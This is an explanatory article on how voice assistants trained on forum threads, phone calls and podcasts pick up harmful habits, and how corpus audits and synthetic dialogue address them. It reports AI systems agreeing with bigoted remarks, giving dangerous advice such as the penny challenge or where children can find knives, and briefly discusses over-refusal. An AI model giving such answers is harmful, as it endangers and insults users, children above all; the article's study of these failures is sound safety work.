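# Harmful and offensive answers from voice assistants trained on public conversations, and what synthetic dialogue can do about them

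## How voice assistants learn from recorded and written conversations

A voice assistant is a computer system that answers spoken requests with speech, such as a smart speaker, a phone assistant or some talking toys. Early ones handled short commands, such as setting a timer. Today's can hold open-ended conversations, which they learned to do partly from forum threads, phone calls, podcasts and other conversations between people that developers could obtain in bulk. People in these conversations insult each other, give bad advice and occasionally encourage each other to do something harmful. A model trained on them can pick up those habits along with the useful ones. Developers can clean the material before training, and can also replace some of it with synthetic dialogue, which a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) writes and a speech synthesiser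 reads out.

### Three models in a row, or one

The older design is the cascaded system. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a text language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One practical advantage is that a filter can check each reply for harmful content while it is still text, before the user hears it. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cascade as a strong baseline for many tasks.

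The weaknesses of a voice assistant built from separate parts come from connecting them. Each part waits for the one before, and *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open voice model from the research lab Kyutai, estimates that the delays add up to several seconds. A transcript also drops the tone of voice. Someone who says "great, thanks a lot" after a bad answer may mean the opposite, but the language model receives only the words. If the recogniser mishears, the language model responds to the wrong words.

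A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate text model in between. To represent sound in a form a language model can use, developers first train a codec, a program that cuts audio into short slices and replaces each slice with a few entries from a fixed list. These entries are tokens, like the word fragments a text model predicts. Moshi's codec produces 12.5 slices per second, each with eight tokens. Developers usually start from a trained text model and extend it to sound, because models trained on speech alone are weak at factual knowledge and reasoning. The speech model therefore inherits whatever the text model learned from written conversations.

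Many speech-to-speech models still take turns with the user. A small separate program, the turn detector, decides when the user has finished, and the large model starts only after that. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account by two OpenAI engineers, explains that the assistant cuts the user off if the detector triggers too early and feels sluggish if it triggers too late. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so either side can interrupt. It can also say "mm-hm" while the user is still talking, which linguists call a backchannel. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech takes up 10 to 20% of speaking time in human conversation.

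In a cascade, written conversations train the language model, which generates the answer, while recorded conversations mostly train the recogniser. Insults in the recordings simply make the recogniser better at transcribing insults. In a speech-to-speech model, both kinds of conversation train the same network, so a rude phone call can influence what the assistant says as well as its tone.

### What the training stages do

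Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text or audio in bulk. Write a conversation as a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on, and let $x_{<t}$ stand for everything before token $x_t$. The model assigns a probability $p$ to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

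The model should give high probability to each token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily, because log *p* falls towards minus infinity as *p* approaches zero.

Suppose that ten people on a forum write "I failed my driving test again." Seven get the reply "Bad luck, what went wrong?" and three get "Do us all a favour and take the bus." If each reply is treated as a single unit and the model gives the kind one probability *p*, its score on the ten threads is 7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*). This formula gives each rude reply the same weight as each kind one, and the score is highest at *p* = 0.7. A model that always answered kindly would have *p* = 1 and the worst possible score, because it would give zero probability to three replies that people wrote. If the best-scoring model draws its replies from these probabilities, it is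 rude three times in ten.

The model's rudeness also depends on the preceding text $x_{<t}$. If the jokes about the bus mostly follow hostile posts, the model learns that link and becomes ruder with hostile users than with polite ones. The average rate of rudeness in the training data may not show this link.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they have chosen. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, so the model still copies its training material. Moshi's first audio training stage used 7 million hours of sound, and its last used about 20,000.

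Developers can also choose whose words the model learns to predict. *The Silent Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a full-duplex model and counts the next-token loss only while the assistant is speaking. A user's insult is then part of the context, but the model is not trained to say it. Moshi's training objective covers both sides of the conversation, although in use the real user's audio replaces the predicted audio. Neither speaker in an ordinary phone call is an assistant, so for recorded calls Défossez and colleagues picked one of the two at random to stand in for Moshi. If that speaker was unpleasant, Moshi was trained to imitate the unpleasant lines.

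Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which people or another model may have marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. A pair could contain the joke about the bus and the kind reply, with the joke marked as worse. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such labels, so developers can only leave the joke out of the training data. Arora and colleagues note that developers can apply both methods to speech models much as they do to text models.

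### Public dialogue corpora

A public dialogue corpus is a collection of human conversations that researchers or companies can obtain and train models on. The main kinds differ in who is talking and who the conversation is for.

Forum and social media threads are the easiest written source to gather in quantity. Developers include some deliberately. Moshi's training text, for example, contains posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Other threads are included as part of general web text, and 87.5% of Moshi's training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Forum writers are often anonymous, and one thread may contain several conversations, so a post is not always a reply to the one before it.

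Film subtitles contain a lot of short, speakable dialogue, but screenwriters wrote it for drama, so characters threaten and deceive each other. Subtitle files also seldom say who is speaking, so developers have to guess where each turn ends. For crowd-written chat, researchers pay people to message each other, often giving them a topic or an invented character to play. These conversations are tidier than forum threads, but there are far fewer of them, and they can sound like two people completing a task.

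Speech researchers have used recorded phone calls for decades. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* holds about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers from across the United States. For each call, one participant phoned in, and a computer then chose and dialled a second and proposed a topic. Podcasts and other web audio are a newer and far larger source. The table draws on the inventories in *DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) and *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

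| Corpus | Source | Hours (approx.) | Separate channel for each speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | US phone calls | 260 | Yes |
| CallHome | Phone calls, several languages | 300 | Yes |
| CANDOR | English video calls | 850 | Yes |
| Fisher | US phone calls | 2,000 | Yes |
| GigaSpeech | Internet audio | 10,000 | No |
| Spotify Podcast Dataset | Podcasts | 60,000 | No |
| J-CHAT | Japanese podcasts and YouTube | 76,000 | No |
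| YODAS | YouTube | 370,000 | No |
| DuplexChat | English and Japanese podcasts | 415,000 | Split by software |

GigaSpeech, the Spotify collection and YODAS mix conversation with other speech, so their totals overstate the amount of dialogue. Even so, the web collections are far larger than the phone-call collections. More podcast audio is still available, since Nakata and colleagues processed only about 2% of the English podcast feeds in the index they used.

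The selection software discards music shows and episodes longer than three hours. It keeps passages in which exactly two people talk, unless one of them does over 80% of the talking. None of its rules concern what the speakers say to each other. Nobody listens to the recordings, because they total 415,000 hours, or about 47 years of continuous sound.

### Fisher, and why each speaker needs a channel

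Open full-duplex models have relied on the Fisher corpus more than any other. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a language-data archive at the University of Pennsylvania, collected Fisher in 2003 with money from the US Department of Defense, which wanted better automatic transcription of phone calls. *Fisher English Training Speech Part 1 Speech* (Cieri, Graff and colleagues, 2004), the catalogue entry for the first half of the corpus, lists the full published corpus as 11,699 calls and about 1,960 hours.

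*The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes a collection of recorded telephone calls between volunteers, recruited through newsgroups, web banners and newspaper advertisements. For most calls, a computer rang two volunteers, who typically did not know each other, and gave them a topic to discuss for up to ten minutes. Volunteers were told at registration that they would be recorded for research and technology development, and they were paid for each full-length call. Most made between one and three calls. The organisers wanted many voices and a wide vocabulary, and they accepted that strangers with a set topic would speak more formally than friends do. Registered callers who know they are being recorded have some reason to behave, which anonymous forum users lack. But the corpus dates from 2003, its speakers mostly come from the United States, and none of them is asking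 a machine for help.

Fisher is useful for full-duplex training because it records each caller on a separate channel. A developer can give the model one channel as what it hears and the other as what it should say, moment by moment. When one caller laughs while the other is talking, the laugh is recorded separately, with its timing intact. Podcasts are usually available only as a single mixed track, which makes it hard to tell who made which sound when the voices overlap.

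Software can try to separate the speakers in a recording, but its errors can harm a voice assistant trained on the result. *Kezek* (2026), which presents a tool for separating speakers, lists three such errors. Some of one person's speech may end up on the other's track, which teaches the model the wrong turn-taking. Short replies such as "mm-hm" tend to disappear, though a full-duplex model needs to learn them. One voice may also leak faintly onto the other's track, so the model learns to treat its own channel as containing two people. The first error is the most troublesome for the study of harmful answers, because it can attribute an insult to the speaker the model is learning to imitate.

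In June 2026, Lu and colleagues counted about 5,000 hours of public conversation suitable for full-duplex training. DuplexChat, released the following month, is about eighty times larger, if one accepts speaker tracks separated by software. In samples of 600 clips, its English part separated the speakers as well as Fisher did and had cleaner sound. But Nakata and colleagues had not yet trained a dialogue model on DuplexChat, so it is unclear whether such tracks can replace Fisher as training data.

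### Why developers write their own dialogue

Safety is one reason to use synthetic dialogue, but probably not the main one. The most obvious reason is that good recordings are scarce. *DialogueSidon* (2026), which describes another tool for separating speakers, compares Fisher's 2,000 hours with the millions of hours that leading speech-generation models use. New recordings are expensive because each conversation needs two people, two-channel equipment, exact timing and privacy safeguards. Lu and colleagues estimate that they cost roughly ten times as much per hour as ordinary single-track speech. A language model and a synthesiser can produce thousands of hours of conversation, with each speaker on a clean, separate track from the start.

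The other reason is that two strangers chatting about a set topic trade opinions and anecdotes, and neither expects the other to explain a tax form or set an alarm. A model that learned only from such conversations would chat well but be a poor assistant. Wu and colleagues make this point about Fisher. In response, they assembled 620,000 hours of mostly synthetic training data, including 70,000 hours of questions and answers in which one side follows instructions. The text collections used to train chatbots do not fill the gap unaltered. Défossez and colleagues tried one and found it full of web addresses, bullet points and long lists, which no one would say aloud, so they had a language model write new conversations in a spoken style.

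Synthetic dialogue still depends partly on public conversation. The language model that writes the scripts learned from web text, including forums, and Moshi's makers used StackExchange posts as starting points for some scripts. With synthetic dialogue, however, a developer decides what the assistant says and can read the script before anyone trains a model on it.

### The assistants on sale in 2026

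According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's voice mode went from a cascade to a single turn-based speech-to-speech model, and then in July 2026 to GPT-Live, which is full-duplex. GPT-Live speaks with the user, but it passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. A user may thus hear, in one voice, answers from two models with different training. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice and dictation features. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a release that lets other companies build on the model, so its behavior may also appear in products with other names.

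Competitors have used different kinds of models to offer a similar experience. In July, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Google's Gemini Live ran on a general Gemini model that also handles text, images and video, while ByteDance's Doubao used a full-duplex model the company had built for speech alone. Google has since released a newer speech model, Gemini 3.8 Live, which Wheatley (2026) covered in September in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*.

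The companies disclose much less about their training data, and most do not publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document released at launch, lists only broad categories: public information from the internet, material from partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It mentions filters and safety classifiers that reduce harmful content, but does not state how many hours of speech were used, which corpora they came from or how much of the speech is synthetic. Lu and colleagues found the same lack of detail across the industry. They add that call centres, smart speakers and apps continually supply companies with conversations that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers who want to trace a harmful answer back to the conversations behind it therefore have to work with open models such as Moshi and open corpora such as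 Fisher, and can only infer how far their results apply to the assistants that most people use.

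## Which answers count as harmful, and what has happened with real products

Tracing a harmful answer to its source, or preventing one, first requires a written definition of which answers count as harmful. People use that definition to label training conversations, and classifiers learn from their labels. If the definition leaves out, say, agreeing with a racist joke, later steps are unlikely to catch the omission.

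### Four kinds of harmful answer

Direct offence is the easiest kind of harm to recognise. One example is the joke telling someone who has failed a driving test to take the bus. An answer may also insult a group of people the user never mentioned.

An assistant can also agree with a user's offensive remark. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) reprints an exchange with Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. A tester said that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered "Heck women" with a sad face.

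Unsafe guidance is advice that could injure someone who follows it. An assistant might state the wrong dose of a painkiller, recommend using a fork to get bread out of a plugged-in toaster, or treat a remark about suicide as small talk.

Finally, an assistant can encourage wrongdoing. For example, if a user says he would like to scratch his neighbour's car, the assistant might suggest waiting until dark. The neighbour is not in the conversation and the user may be pleased with the answer, so a developer who relies on user complaints will probably never hear about it.

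Dinan and colleagues instead sort harmful answers by the system's role in the harm. In the instigator effect, the system starts the harm by producing something offensive. In the yea-sayer effect, it goes along with harm that the user started. They also name this effect after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which built replies from users' own phrases without understanding them. In the impostor effect, the user wrongly trusts the system as an expert and receives unsafe advice in a situation where someone could get hurt.

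Direct offence, agreement and unsafe guidance closely match these three effects. Encouragement of wrongdoing falls under two of them, because an assistant may propose a crime or merely approve of it.

The effects call for different repairs. Dinan and colleagues think better data and modelling choices could remedy the instigator effect. But to avoid being a yea-sayer or an impostor, a system has to recognise when a user has said something hateful or is in danger, and deleting bad examples does not teach it to do so. They cite a 2018 experiment by Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, who trained a simple model on filtered conversations. Its output was less offensive, but it still sometimes seemed to flirt or retaliate when abused. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a current assistant would do this. The reasoning still applies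 to synthetic dialogue, because an assistant gets no practice answering rude users if every user in the scripts is polite.

People also agree more easily on whether advice is unsafe than on whether a remark is offensive. Dinan and colleagues note that offence is partly subjective and depends on the audience, and that what counts as going along with a harmful remark may depend on cultural norms. Bad advice often has measurable effects, such as physical injury, so a developer can ask a pharmacist or an electrician to settle many cases. To judge offence, the developer needs several labellers from different backgrounds and should expect them to disagree.

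### Answers that are harmful only in context

Some answers that look harmless on their own are harmful in context, such as "I think so" in reply to the claim that everyone of a certain race is violent. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called DiaSafety around such cases. Its six categories overlap with the four kinds of harmful answer but do not match them exactly.

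| DiaSafety category | Example | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Offending User | The user calls the chatbot a troll, and it returns the accusation | Direct offence |
| Risk Ignorance | The user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot calls it a good option | Unsafe guidance |
| Unauthorized Expertise | The user asks whether pneumonia can cause blood in urine, and the chatbot confirms it and mentions death | Unsafe guidance |
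| Toxicity Agreement | The user applauds a man for using violence, and the chatbot agrees | Agreement, or encouragement of wrongdoing |
| Biased Opinion | The user will fly over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that people there are lazy | Direct offence |
| Sensitive Topic Continuation | The user asks about Donald Trump, and the chatbot calls him a liar | None |

DiaSafety contains about 11,000 labelled pairs of remarks and replies. Most come from Reddit, and chatbots generated some of the others. For three of the categories, three paid workers judged each pair and the majority decided. Classifiers labelled the medical advice and agreement categories, and human checks on samples of 200 found their accuracy to be above 92%. The agreement classifier was trained partly on a version of the Switchboard phone calls in which annotators had marked the function of each utterance.

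Workers also saw each reply without the remark before it, and the researchers kept only replies that looked safe on their own. A filter that reads only the assistant's side therefore has little evidence that a reply is harmful. Sun and colleagues found that existing tools failed badly on the dataset, including Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier (a model that scores text for offensive content). A classifier they trained on the remarks and replies together did much better. The problem with the filters does not depend on which model wrote the reply, although the chatbots tested in 2021 are now obsolete. A developer who filters replies in a cascaded system needs to give the filter the user's words too, and the recogniser may have transcribed those words wrongly.

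Two of the categories are stricter than most developers would want. Sun and colleagues count medical advice from a general chatbot as unsafe, even if it is right, because the chatbot has no medical qualification. They drew candidate unsafe examples from a collection of real medical consultations. An assistant that followed this rule would over-refuse, declining many ordinary health questions because they resemble harmful ones. It seems more useful to ask whether a listener who acted on the answer could come to harm. The other category is opinions on sensitive topics, which Sun and colleagues left out of the dataset because what counts as sensitive varies so much between regions and individuals.

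### What changes when the answer is spoken

Everyone in the room can hear a smart speaker's answer. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Alana, a chatbot that read aloud a *Washington Post* article containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead." An adult reading the newspaper would see nothing wrong with the sentence. A domestic abuse helpline number is useful on a phone screen, but reading it aloud may put the user at risk if the abuser is in the next room. The assistant usually cannot reliably detect who is listening.

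Spoken answers are also harder to check than search results. A results page shows who published a piece of advice and links to the full text. An assistant tends to read out a single extract in a confident voice, and the listener cannot glance back over it. Some assistants name the website, but few people will look for the page.

Tone can also make polite words hurtful. In a Cambridge University study of Gabbo, a talking toy, a five-year-old told the toy "I love you," and it responded with a reminder to keep interactions within the guidelines, according to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*. A text filter would pass that reply. Parents in the study also found that Gabbo did not detect children's interruptions and talked over them. In the University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*, the researchers worry that children who confide in a toy instead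 of an adult may get comfort from neither if the toy misreads their emotions.

Full-duplex models add a difficulty that text chatbots do not have. A backchannel such as "mm-hm" often means only "go on," but after a racist remark it can sound like approval. Developers who don't want a model to agree with offensive remarks have to decide whether backchannels count as agreement. Labeling them from a transcript would be hard, because whether "mm-hm" means "go on" or "quite right" depends mostly on voice and timing.

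### Medical answers

The best-known measurement of harm from voice assistants' medical answers dates from 2018. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Participants asked in their own words, as many times as they liked, until they decided what to do or gave up. The researchers then rated each decision on a standard scale of harm to patients.

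Participants attempted 394 tasks and reached a decision in 168. Of those decisions, 49 (29%) could have harmed the patient, including 27 that could have been fatal. Potentially harmful decisions made up only about 12% of all attempts, because the assistants' most common failure was giving participants nothing they could use. Only eight participants used a voice assistant regularly, and the tasks included emergencies and drug interactions, so neither percentage describes everyday use.

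Dinan and colleagues reprint one exchange from the study. A participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock and labelled it with the back pain. The participant took this to mean that drinking was safe until ten. The researchers rated the possible harm as death. Siri had mistaken the question for a different request and gave no medical advice. Making the training conversations more polite or accurate would not obviously have prevented this.

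Today's assistants have far more medical knowledge, but a later experiment with text chatbots suggests that lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios. When the language models were given the written scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from the ones the model offered. The experiment used models from 2024 and did not involve speech. Tests of voice assistants should still include a person who has to decide what to do, because grading the models' answers alone would have missed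 most of the failures in this experiment.

### Where the words came from in earlier incidents

Dinan and colleagues think that looking only at the training data is too simple a way to explain rude or dangerous assistants. The well-known incidents support their view, although news stories tend to blame the data.

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day after it produced racist and misogynistic messages. The company had described Tay's original training data as cleaned and filtered. Users supplied much of the abuse after the launch, both by getting Tay to repeat their words and through what it learned from them. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack exploiting a weakness in the system. Dinan and colleagues name the instigator effect after Tay, although a good deal of what it wrote was closer to parroting. Microsoft needed to limit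 what the chatbot could learn from strangers or repeat after them, and a cleaner corpus would have done little to help.

Public conversation had a more direct role in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams tried out chatbots on Amazon's customers. Reuters reported in December 2018 that one chatbot had told a user, "Kill your foster parents." The chatbot had quoted a Reddit post without the surrounding discussion. Reuters also reported that a team from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh found that its chatbot developed a nasty personality after training on Reddit comments.

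These are two separate faults, though both involve Reddit. The Heriot-Watt chatbot had learned a manner of speaking from its training material, so its developers could try to fix the fault by changing that material. The other chatbot recited a sentence from a collection it searched during conversation, which even flawless training would not have prevented. Alana's statement about Santa Claus was the second kind of fault, since the chatbot also read it out from a text.

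In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa proposed pushing a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching the exposed prongs with a penny, which can cause a fire or a severe electric shock. It had taken the instructions from a web page about the "penny challenge," a stunt circulating on social media. Someone reading the page could have seen what sort of article it was, but the girl heard the instructions as a direct answer to her question. Fortunately, her mother was there. Amazon said it had corrected the error.

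GPT-Live and similar products hand some questions to a model that searches the web, so harmful material can still reach the assistant that way. A developer who has checked every training conversation also has to check what the assistant finds while a user is waiting.

### Talking toys in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent cases involve toys. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for the 2026 edition of its annual toy safety report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two toys, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and helped the researchers find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, suggested looking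 for plastic bags under the kitchen sink and gave advice on floggers and safe words.

Most of these answers would be fine if an adult had asked. An adult who wants to know where people keep plastic bags should get an answer, and an assistant for adults is arguably better if it can discuss sex frankly. The same answers are harmful when given to a three-year-old. A definition of unsafe guidance therefore has to specify the user as well as the words. Otherwise, developers will have to choose between a dangerous toy and an adult assistant that refuses ordinary requests, such as help finding scissors.

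R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, points to the same mismatch. The models inside the toys are designed for adults, and AI companies leave it to toy makers to make them safe. PIRG also found that the filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only one question per session would have overestimated the safety of both toys. These findings don't link the harmful answers to a particular set of training conversations. The models must have learned about floggers somewhere, but that knowledge is not a defect in a model designed for adults.

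Other testers reported similar behaviour. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts how NBC News easily coaxed a plush cat from Contixo into graphic descriptions of gang rape and executions. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that one toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, which is almost the original form of the ELIZA effect. In January 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of toys' answers unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). Safety testers usually try to provoke bad answers, so that figure does not measure how often toys give them in ordinary play.

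The BBC's test of November 2026 is harder to classify. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how a reporter questioned My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush rabbit on sale in the UK, about where babies come from. When she asked it to define the word "sexual," the toy answered, "I can't help with killing you." It told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. When she pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm, it apologised.

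The toy appears to have misheard her. If so, the language model may have given a nearly right answer to the wrong transcript. Alternatively, a filter may have reacted to the word "sexual" and selected the wrong stock message, or the model may have produced a bad answer. The first explanation calls for work on the recogniser, the second on the filter and the third on the training data. An outsider cannot tell which is correct without the toy's internal records. The BBC could not find out who makes the toy. It is also called Doubao, like ByteDance's assistant, but that does not establish who built it or which model it runs.

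A second toy in the BBC test, Grem from the US company Curio, referred awkward questions to adults. The BBC also had families try both toys at home. Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben”* for the Hungarian site Hír.ma, reported that the children heard nothing dangerous, but the parents were disappointed because Grem talked too much and the rabbit was slow to respond. Their experience suggests that a toy can fail on certain questions from a reporter and still seem merely tedious at home, though a few families are too small a sample to show that such faults are rare.

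Manufacturers can improve their products. In 2025 PIRG found that Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, would talk about sex at length and tell users where to find knives, and the company suspended sales. In the 2026 tests Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo also promised a review after PIRG's 2025 tests, but its bunny failed again. We don't know what either company changed, so we can't tell from these cases whether retraining, a different model or a stricter filter works best.

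On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Amazon had removed most of them by early December, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported for Newsweek that Amazon now requires brands to get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys and still sold AI companions for adults. eBay had not taken similar steps.

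The removal is weak evidence about any single toy's answers. Amazon took down Miko's products, although PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in the Miko 3 robot and, according to the company, had found its safeguards the most consistent. Amazon also removed Curio's toys, although Grem had done well with the BBC. Some of the complaints were about privacy, which is separate from what a toy says. PIRG found that a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while a setting meant to prevent this was switched on.

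Better answers may no longer be enough for a company that wants to sell a talking toy. Giella reports that California will impose a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on certain toys for children aged 12 and under begins on 22 February.

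## Checking a dialogue corpus for harmful content

After defining harm in writing, a developer needs to find out how much harmful material a corpus contains. The largest corpora are too big for people to listen to in full, so the developer labels a sample by hand against the definition and runs an automatic classifier over the whole corpus. The number of turns the classifier flags (a turn is what one person says before the other speaks) can be far from the number that are harmful. The developer therefore uses the hand labels to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, corrects its count, and reports a rate for each source.

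### Sampling and labelling by hand

Harmful turns are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. If 2% of turns are harmful, 1,000 random turns will include about 20 harmful ones. That is enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.3% and 3.1%, but too few to judge a classifier. A classifier that caught 16 of the 20 might catch anywhere from 58% to 92% of harmful turns in the long run.

For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 Reddit threads at random, half of them from forums known for abuse, then added 1,000 threads whose last comment a classifier had judged offensive. The second batch supplies many harmful examples, but it cannot show how common they are, and it favours kinds of offence the classifier could already recognise. A developer who enriches a sample this way should also label a random sample of the turns the classifier passed as harmless, to find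 offensive ones it missed.

Five paid workers labelled each thread. Pairs of workers agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a comment was offensive, but most comments are harmless, so even careless labellers would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. It was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for whether a reply agreed or disagreed with an earlier comment. Baheti and colleagues counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five workers said so. Requiring three would have given lower rates from the same labels, so an audit should state its rule along with its result.

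### Word lists, text classifiers and language-model judges

Developers measure a detection tool's errors with recall, the share of harmful turns that the tool flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The simplest tool is a word list, which flags any turn that contains a listed word or phrase but misses harmful remarks in ordinary language. Baheti and colleagues checked offensive replies against a list of 378 terms. The list matched 66% of the offensive replies written by Reddit users, but only 3% of those from DialoGPT, an early chatbot. DialoGPT's makers had trained it on Reddit threads after removing those with offensive phrases. A developer using only the list would have thought DialoGPT almost harmless, although annotators marked 179 of its 2,000 replies as offensive.

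Word lists can also remove a great deal of conversation. *MDIA* (2022), which presents a dialogue corpus in 46 languages, translated 100 toxic English phrases with Google's translator and deleted every comment that contained one of the results. This removed 22.5% of the dialogues. The paper concluded from human checks of several languages that the rule worked, but those checks looked for toxic comments in what remained, so they cannot show how much harmless conversation was deleted.

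A text classifier, which usually gives a score between 0 and 1, can detect an insult that contains no word on a blocklist. For years researchers mostly used Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It will shut down on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. The service scores each text in isolation, so it misses replies that are harmful only in context. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such turns in a real corpus are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted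 as toxic fell by 49%. Anyone comparing two corpora scored in different years could have mistaken a change in the model for a difference between the corpora. Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and has many of the same biases.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to check a conversation against a written definition of harmful content. It can take into account the user's remark as well as the reply, and a developer can revise the definition without collecting thousands of new labels. Its errors depend on the model and the wording of the instructions, so a developer has to measure them again after changing either.

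### What audits of dialogue corpora found

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) reported an early audit in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*. They ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language over four written dialogue corpora. They also trained two small dialogue models on the Twitter corpus and checked the models' replies the same way. The table includes one of these models.

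| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions of politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu technical support chat | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Twitter-trained model, replies drawn at random | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| The same model, choosing highly probable replies | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Offensive language was about 35 times as common in the political discussions as in the Ubuntu technical support chat. The rate needs reporting by source, because an average over a corpus that mixed the two would describe neither. The Ubuntu figure needed correcting by hand because the classifier had labelled talk of "killing a process," which means stopping a program, as hate speech. The film figure is probably too low as a measure of harm in general, since this kind of classifier is not built to detect polite threats or bad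 medical advice.

The last two rows fit the earlier example of the failed driving test. The model was about as offensive as its training data when it drew replies according to their probabilities, and much less offensive when it searched for the most probable replies, presumably because a rude reply is seldom the most likely one. The models were tiny by today's standards, and Henderson and colleagues checked the classifier only by reading samples of its output, so the comparison between rows is more informative than any single percentage.

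Baheti and colleagues measured how often people agree with an offensive remark, which this classifier could not do. In their labelled threads, 42% of Reddit users' replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive comments. The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly scroll past it, so those who reply tend to be sympathetic. Half of the threads were chosen because their last comment looked offensive, and a reply that endorses an insult usually counts as offensive too, so the 42% is probably somewhat inflated. But in an automatic count over 5 million threads, users were also about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with others.

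The chatbots showed a weaker version of the same pattern. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. DialoGPT was trained on Reddit, and Baheti and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to continue a Reddit thread, so neither result describes a modern assistant with its own instructions. The finding about people is more useful for choosing training data today. A forum corpus contains many examples of the yea-sayer effect even if its users are agreeable on most subjects.

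Agreement is also hard to detect automatically. The best F1 score in the study was 0.71 for classifying offensiveness, but only 0.39 for identifying replies that agreed with an earlier comment. A developer who wants to know how often speakers in a corpus endorse bigotry will have to rely mostly on hand labels.

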